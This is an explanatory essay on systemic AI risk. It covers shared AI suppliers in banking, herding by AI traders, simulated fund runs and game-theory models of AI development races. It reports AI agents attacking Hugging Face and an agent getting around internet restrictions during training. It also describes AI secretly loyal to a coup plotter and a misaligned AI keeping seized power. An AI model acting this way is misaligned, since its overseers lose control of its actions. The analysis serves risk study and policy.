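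In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare restored most of its service within a few hours. An interruption of that length would matter much more to a bank whose AI agents moved money than to one whose staff used a chatbot to draft letters.

A government can cut off access for much longer. The ESRB reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models for all customers, citing US export controls that restricted them to US nationals. A bank in Frankfurt that relied on those models would have lost them as completely as in a technical failure, but no engineer could have restored them. All but one of the leading AI providers that the EU's financial sector uses have their headquarters outside the EU. Court rulings could also cut off access. Cecchetti and colleagues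 warn that an adverse decision in the unresolved lawsuits over the use of copyrighted material to train AI could shut down a provider's service.

Accidents at suppliers already cause trouble for banks. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports ECB figures showing that about a fifth of cyber incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers, particularly those that ran banks' IT systems. Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major incidents. But about four fifths of incidents began elsewhere, so a bank that did everything itself would still have had many failures.

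### When a shared model is wrong

A flaw in a shared model could do more damage than an outage because banks may act on the model's results for years. Suppose ten banks use the same model to judge loans, and it rates a certain kind of property loan as very safe when it isn't. For every €100 of assets, each bank has €20 in these loans and €8 of its own capital to absorb losses. If the loans lose 15 per cent of their value, each bank loses €3 and has €5 of capital left.

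A single bank in this position could sell the loans or raise money from investors. That is much harder when ten banks try at once, because the most likely buyers of the loans have made the same mistake. The banks' sales push the falling price down further.

The usual stress tests could miss this danger because, as Cecchetti and colleagues explain, they trace how losses spread between banks that have lent to one another. Two banks that have never done business together can still make the same bad loans because they use the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues add that AI may be least reliable about rare disasters because it learns from past data. If all banks underestimate the same disaster, none will have put enough money aside for it.

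Discovering the flaw can also start a panic. Depositors normally assume their money is safe, so they have no reason to investigate their bank. If news got out that a widely used model had misjudged thousands of loans, they might not know which banks were in trouble and might withdraw their money from all of them. Even a healthy bank could then run out of cash, because it can't quickly sell its 30-year mortgages. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in another person after seeing it make a mistake, which could make such a panic more sudden.

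Banks build their systems from much the same commercial software and free open-source components, so one flaw can give an attacker a way into many of them. The ESRB expects AI to make these shared flaws more dangerous by reducing the time defenders have to respond. People who find a serious flaw often give the developer up to 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Once a patch is out, attackers can use it to work out how to exploit the flaw, so customers need to install it quickly. Working out an attack from a patch used to take skilled people days or weeks, but the latest AI models can reportedly do it in much less than a day.

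Banks then have to choose between installing the patch immediately, which may break something, as CrowdStrike's update did, and testing it for a week, which gives attackers a week to get in. When hundreds of banks face this choice about the same component on the same day, either option could cause many of them to fail together.

A bank can't solve this problem alone because it can't repair its suppliers' code, and it may not know which code it depends on. An EU law called DORA requires most financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and widely used open-source components.

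### When different systems react in the same way

Financial firms can also cause a crisis when their AI systems are all working as intended. Suppose an investment fund has $100 million of assets, funded by $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowing. If the price of the assets falls by 2 per cent, they are worth $98 million and the fund's own share is $8 million. To keep its assets at ten times its own money, the fund has to reduce them to $80 million by selling $18 million worth, almost a fifth of what it owns.

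When one fund sells on its AI's recommendation, other investors can buy. But if many funds use AI that reads the same news and recommends the same sale within seconds, there may be few buyers, so prices fall further and the funds have to sell again. Human traders who missed the news might have slowed this down.

Danielsson (2024) studies such dangers with a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. In the model, AI makes crises faster and more severe by worsening existing problems in finance, such as heavy borrowing and cash shortages. Firms' AI systems process information quickly, often from the same data, and each firm has more reason to sell when it expects others to sell.

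He suggests that financial authorities build their own AI, connect it directly to the AI of the firms they supervise, and set up emergency support that starts automatically. That could help if a run took an hour and officials needed a weekend to agree on a rescue. But automatic support could start after a false alarm, or encourage firms to take more risk because they expect help.

Financial herding is much older than modern AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that people in finance learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies already supply more than half of the market for risk management systems. Automated trading has also caused sudden crashes, including one in American share futures on 6 May 2010. So far, prices have usually recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could bring the same speed to parts of finance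 that still move slowly.

### A simulated run on a fund

Whether AI investors react alike may depend on the kind of AI. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which several AI agents own shares in an investment fund and each decides independently whether to cash them in. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the agents do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if they all cash in. In between, each agent does best by doing what the others do.

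Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. These agents all cashed in their shares, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of how much each choice is worth and updates it after each result:

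new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Here α sets how strongly the agent responds to the latest result. Suppose, as a made-up example, that leaving a fund always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. If α is one half, a single bad result cuts the agent's estimate of staying from 1.8 to 0.9, so the agent now prefers to leave even though the fund is sound. It then learns nothing more about staying unless it sometimes tries it again at random.

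The other agents were language models. They never left when the economy was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, some left and some stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. The instructions contained nothing about what to expect from the others, so different copies made different guesses. When the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength, the copies' expectations became more similar and they acted alike. The same kind of information made no difference to the Q-learning agents.

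The result suggests that institutions with the same model won't necessarily all do the same thing. Copies of one language model disagreed about whether to withdraw, while simple agents that had each learned from their own experience all withdrew. But disagreement isn't necessarily safe, because a fund manager who can't predict withdrawals doesn't know how much cash to keep. And once the language models agreed, they could all withdraw as easily as they could all stay.

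The simulation is also much simpler than a real market. It had one fund, no human investors and no rumours, and trading firms may use more sophisticated methods than Q-learning. It provides better evidence that the type of AI matters than it does about how any particular fund would behave.

The ECB researchers suggest circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. A pause gives people time to check whether the news justifies the sales. Pauses work less well for bank deposits, since customers who suddenly can't withdraw their money may panic more.

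### Does it help to use several suppliers?

An institution that uses a second AI provider as a precaution can still lose both at once if they depend on the same company. The Cloudflare fault would have stopped work at a bank that used ChatGPT with Claude as its backup, if it reached both through their websites. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a November study in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn of this problem. Separate AI products may use the same model, cloud company or technical services. Products that share none of these may still make similar bad decisions because they learned from similar data.

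The study is based on interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. It did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, but it does show why insurers are concerned. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the companies depend on one provider and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion in one year out of a hundred.

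Even a small shared dependency can remove much of the benefit of a second supplier. Suppose two AI services are each down 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if 0.2 percentage points of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they share, they will be down together for nearly 18 hours a year.

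A backup can also be too small when everyone needs it. Suppose provider A does half of all the AI work in banking, and B and C each do a quarter and could take on 20 per cent more than they do now. If one bank switches from A, it will easily find room, so a bank that tests its backup on an ordinary day won't discover the problem. But if A fails and all its customers try to switch, B and C can accept only a fifth of its work.

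Changing suppliers does even less to prevent similar reactions, since two well-informed models may both recommend selling for good reasons. Funds would probably do more by holding extra cash or borrowing less, so they could wait while others sold.

A bank can avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A fault at the developer or a new export control would not stop a model the bank had already downloaded. But the model could still contain a flaw that affects all its users, and each user would have to install the fix. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that decentralised open models could escape oversight and create risks that regulators can't see.

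The safest backup for essential work may be one that doesn't use AI. A bank could keep simple fixed rules for approving small payments and enough trained staff to handle the most urgent large ones. This backup costs money every year and may never be needed, so banks under pressure to cut costs may drop it.

### The case for large suppliers

A few large suppliers might be safer than many small ones. According to CNA, the ECB said in November that outsourcing to large providers could make banks more resilient, because these providers often have early access to the best security AI and know how to use it. Some firms in Project Glasswing, for example, found and published many more flaws than before. A small bank could hardly do the same for software it wrote itself, and a large supplier can fix a flaw once for thousands of customers.

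Another reason, according to the ESRB, is that some security costs, including specialist staff and licences for defensive tools, are the same for a small institution as for a large one. A small bank therefore has to spend a larger share of its income to reach the same standard, or accept a lower one.

The worse it is for banks to fail together, the safer a large shared supplier has to be. Suppose ten banks each use a different small supplier, and each supplier has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious failure that costs its bank €1 billion. Together, the banks lose an average of €100 million a year. Now suppose they all use one large supplier. If a joint failure costs €20 billion, twice as much as ten separate failures, the large supplier is the better choice only if its annual failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. If a joint failure sets off a financial crisis and costs €100 billion, the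 rate has to be below 0.1 per cent.

Large suppliers could plausibly be twice as reliable as small ones, and they might be ten times as reliable in some kinds of work. But nobody has measured how much it would cost if AI failed at many banks at once. Whether the extra reliability is worth that risk may also depend on the task. If ten banks lose a tool that summarises meetings, their combined loss is about ten times that of one bank, so they should choose the most reliable supplier. If they all lose the ability to make payments, they can't help one another's customers, and the total loss could be far more than ten times that of one bank.

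A large supplier can also do a lot to make a joint failure less likely. If it sends each update to 1 per cent of its customers and waits a few hours before updating the rest, a fault like CrowdStrike's would crash thousands of machines instead of millions. Waiting is riskier when the update repairs a flaw that attackers can exploit within hours, because the other 99 per cent of customers stay exposed in the meantime.

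## Do more competing developers raise or lower catastrophic risk?

As with a bank's AI suppliers, having several developers makes the world safer only if they don't all fail together. If competition makes all of them less careful, each new developer could add more danger than protection.

### How competition can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures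 hostility between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains *s* × *d*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected benefit by *d*/2. The team benefits overall whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams keep cutting until *s* reaches one half. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. If both had kept *s* at 1, each would still have won half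 the time and there would have been no disaster.

With *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Extra teams lower it because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by taking risks. A higher µ means ability matters more than cutting corners, so teams take fewer risks.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up in capability and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing one just under 0.3, and it would prefer a nearly 30 per cent chance of success to letting the leader succeed. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2.

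The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility makes disaster more likely, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But at low hostility, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If the importance of capability (µ) is 5 and hostility (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case,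 and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model also assumes that a team can always choose complete safety, so a team without rivals would never cause a disaster. A real monopolist might be careless or not know how to make its AI safe. A reader discussing the model in *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world, in which case precautions would not always slow them down. Most importantly for LeCun's argument, nobody in the model can contain a disaster once it has begun, so the model shows how rivals might make one another less careful but leaves out the protection they might provide.

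### Luck, secrecy and trust

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. For two states, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The parameter *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, so public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information unless small leads nearly decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

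Knowing that a rival has stopped can matter more than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. The firms may race until disaster occurs if they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, or if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops.

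*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. In this model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and pace themselves when it is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models, as AI companies do now. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models races in which the winner gains a large advantage, and finds that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

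*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects risk when their total resources are fixed. In the model, more firms means more of those resources go to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because staying out would give up the chance to win without protecting them from a catastrophe.

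Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the effect. In this model, labs choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least:

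*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting. κ is how much a one-month head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything at stake. The loss from waiting is multiplied by *N* because each lab considers only its own share of the danger. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the threshold would be only 0.25 per cent because no lab could lose the prize by waiting.

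| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Its figures of 18 months and 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows follow from the model, which leaves out foreign rivals and the benefits of AI to customers. The numbers are therefore not forecasts, but in the model, going from three labs to two helps much less than a common rule for all three.

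The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down a little. In Gan's model with *N* labs, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is less. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down, but with four the prize has to be more than eight times what each lab would keep. One lab's slowdown is therefore less likely to spread when there are more labs.

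There is little evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

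Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did players' general attitude to risk, so the results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make unsafe choices when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just made one, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Every race also had just two players, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a third competitor would have.

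### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in a statement that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

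Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the racing model predicts, since a leader in the model can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. But a company that wanted to earn more would also have a reason to cite competition. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

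Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals. On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It said it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

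The pauses show that a company can slow down without an agreement, but they are weaker evidence that competition doesn't reduce safety. Both companies had already lost control of some of their agents, and further accidents could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. The racing model leaves out these private costs, which give a company its own reason to be careful. A danger that would fall mostly on other people, or that had not yet caused an accident, might not have led to a pause. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widespread or hard to trace.

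Company leaders had already said they would rather slow down together. In January an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

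Both interpretations fit the companies' behaviour. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that a company may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to keep up. But a company would also support rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. A leading company's support would be more convincing evidence of the first motive if it accepted limits that restrict it more than its smaller rivals, such as a cap on the largest training runs.

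On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the first agreement after these calls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no such cap. Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

These events don't show whether more developers increase the risk, because the number of leading developers hardly changed during the year. They do support the narrower claim that companies consider their rivals when deciding how cautious they can be.

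### The case for more developers

A coup normally needs help from many people. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that AI more capable than human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could make most of that help unnecessary. They identify three dangers:

- **Obedient AI staff:** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
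- **Secret loyalties:** Someone could train an AI to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. An army might buy such a system without knowing.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup.

Forethought's report summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and says one could happen even in an established democracy. Its proposed remedies include auditing AI for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems with several groups and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's AI joined a coup, an army that also used another supplier's AI would still have some systems to resist with.

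More companies don't remove the danger inside each one. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration within an AI project separately from concentration between projects. If five chief executives each control all their company's AI, five people could attempt a coup. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of trying, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one such company. With one company, the overall risk is 1 per cent. With five, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10 per cent. The overall risk falls to about 0.5 per cent if rivals reduce the success rate to 5 per cent, but rises to about 2 per cent if they reduce it only to 20 per cent.

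Competing developers also offer little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. If every leading developer were in one country, its head of state might take control of several companies almost as easily as one. Having developers in several countries would make this harder, but competition between those countries could encourage a race.

A coup might also lead to an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* observed that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

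Other developers have the staff and computing power to check a company's claims about its models. Anthropic, for example, tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. If there were only one leading company, outside experts might depend on it for access and be less willing to criticise it. Competitors have a different bias, since they benefit from making a rival's model look dangerous or incompetent.

The last argument for having several developers is that they may not all make the same mistake. Whether this makes people safer depends on how many systems have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a single careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of building a dangerous system, and competition among five developers raises each one's chance to 10 per cent. If the developers' failures are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one system is dangerous but only a one in 100,000 chance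 that all five are. Having five developers instead of one therefore makes a catastrophe much more likely if a single dangerous system can cause it, but much less likely if all five have to fail.

If one system is dangerous, the others might be able to stop it. For five developers to be as safe as one, they would have to prevent a catastrophe in about 88 per cent of the cases where at least one system was dangerous. That would be difficult in a field such as biology, where attackers seem to have the advantage. If all five systems shared the same flaw, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, there might be no safe system to stop the others.

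### Disasters that nobody chooses

A catastrophe could also happen without a careless developer, a coup or a rogue AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause.

In one scenario, companies gradually hand over management and production to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from human businesses. They keep expanding production and use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. People understand what is happening too late to stop it.

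Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues in much the same way no matter which people or machines carry out its parts. Wars and economies are his most obvious examples. If one company in the production web refused to pollute a river, a competitor would take its customers and pollute the river instead.

Competition could leave every owner worse off even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Suppose 100 companies, each with one owner, can use a process that earns $5 million but causes $10 million of damage, spread equally among the 100 owners. An owner whose company uses the process gains $5 million and bears only $100,000 of the damage it causes, so each AI recommends it. When all 100 companies use it, every owner gains $5 million but suffers $10 million of damage, a net loss of $5 million.

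Critics replied that the story depends on some failure of alignment. An aligned company could be just as automated and efficient as the others and would still spend its profits in its shareholders' interests. Since shareholders want to survive, their AI systems would warn them about the river and help them negotiate. An agreement to give up the process would leave all 100 owners better off, and capable AI could help them draft and enforce it. Some researchers therefore think that making each AI do what its operator wants is still the most useful work.

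This is a good reply if agreements are easy to make. They may not be, since several leaders of AI companies say they would prefer to slow down together but have not agreed to do so. The reply also covers only people whom some AI represents. Someone who owns no shares and has lost their job to AI might have no say in the negotiations. However, the evidence for Critch's account is thin. Another reader asked for a detailed study of even one such process, with proof that it existed and an explanation of how it would lead to catastrophe.

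Changing the number of developers would do little about this danger, because the competition is between the companies that use AI. A thousand companies could compete in this way while renting the same model from one developer. Defensive AI would not help much either, because it could look for an intruder or a rogue system, but in Critch's story every company is behaving normally. Environmental laws, taxes and treaties are the usual remedies for this kind of harm.

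### A few regulated developers, a joint project or open weights

Policymakers can choose something between a single developer and an unrestricted race. Each option reduces some risks and increases others:

| Arrangement | Risks that fall | Risks that rise |
|---|---|---|
| A few regulated developers | Racing, careless newcomers | Shared mistakes, protection of existing companies, government control of all developers |
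| A joint international project | Racing between countries | Seizure of the project, one mistake affecting everyone |
| Open-weight release | Control by one company, sudden loss of access | Misuse, dangerous models that nobody can withdraw |

With a few regulated developers, the rules probably matter more than how many developers there are. In Gan's model, a common rule for three labs reduces the chance of catastrophe far more than removing one of them. Even a rule that could delay AI by at most 12 months would lower that chance from 75 to 47 per cent. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed is less effective, because the labs speed up in response. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance would still be about 54 per cent.

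Keeping at least two or three developers would also preserve the independent suppliers that Davidson and colleagues recommend. A regulator that made them all use the same safety methods could undermine that independence by giving them the same weaknesses. Regulators might also have to help the remaining companies. According to the University of Chicago article, when few firms compete, giving each more resources can improve safety because they can then pursue both safety work and progress.

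A joint international project would remove the reason for its members to race each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports this kind of cooperation. It argues that racing may not be in any country's interest, because racing increases the danger to the country doing it and makes its opponents more likely to race too. It therefore rejects the common view that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. Cooperation would still have to overcome the mistrust that makes countries race, and a country outside the project could keep racing.

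The project would become an obvious target, because whoever controlled it might face no rival able to resist. Its members would therefore need strong safeguards, such as requiring several countries to approve each major training run. They would also lose the chance to compare independently built systems. Several teams within the project could reduce this loss by building separate systems and checking one another's work.

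Countries could also cooperate without merging their projects. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the leading country shares some discoveries and the trailing country agrees not to pursue a particular technology. Each side can have its own reason to keep the agreement. But when the rewards for leading are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leading country is.

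A government could instead start its own project and tell it to put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that this can make private competitors more cautious, even though it adds another developer. An entrant determined to win can have the opposite effect.

Open release could in theory remove the incentive to race. Gan considers an ideal version in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each has to consider all the danger its research creates, because its research advances everyone's AI. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Open-weight models are much less open than this, because the developer may keep its training methods and its next model secret.

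Open weights make it harder for one company to keep AI for itself, but they help attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can undo a release. A delay before each release would give defenders time to repair flaws, but it would also give the developer a private head start, which is part of why companies race.
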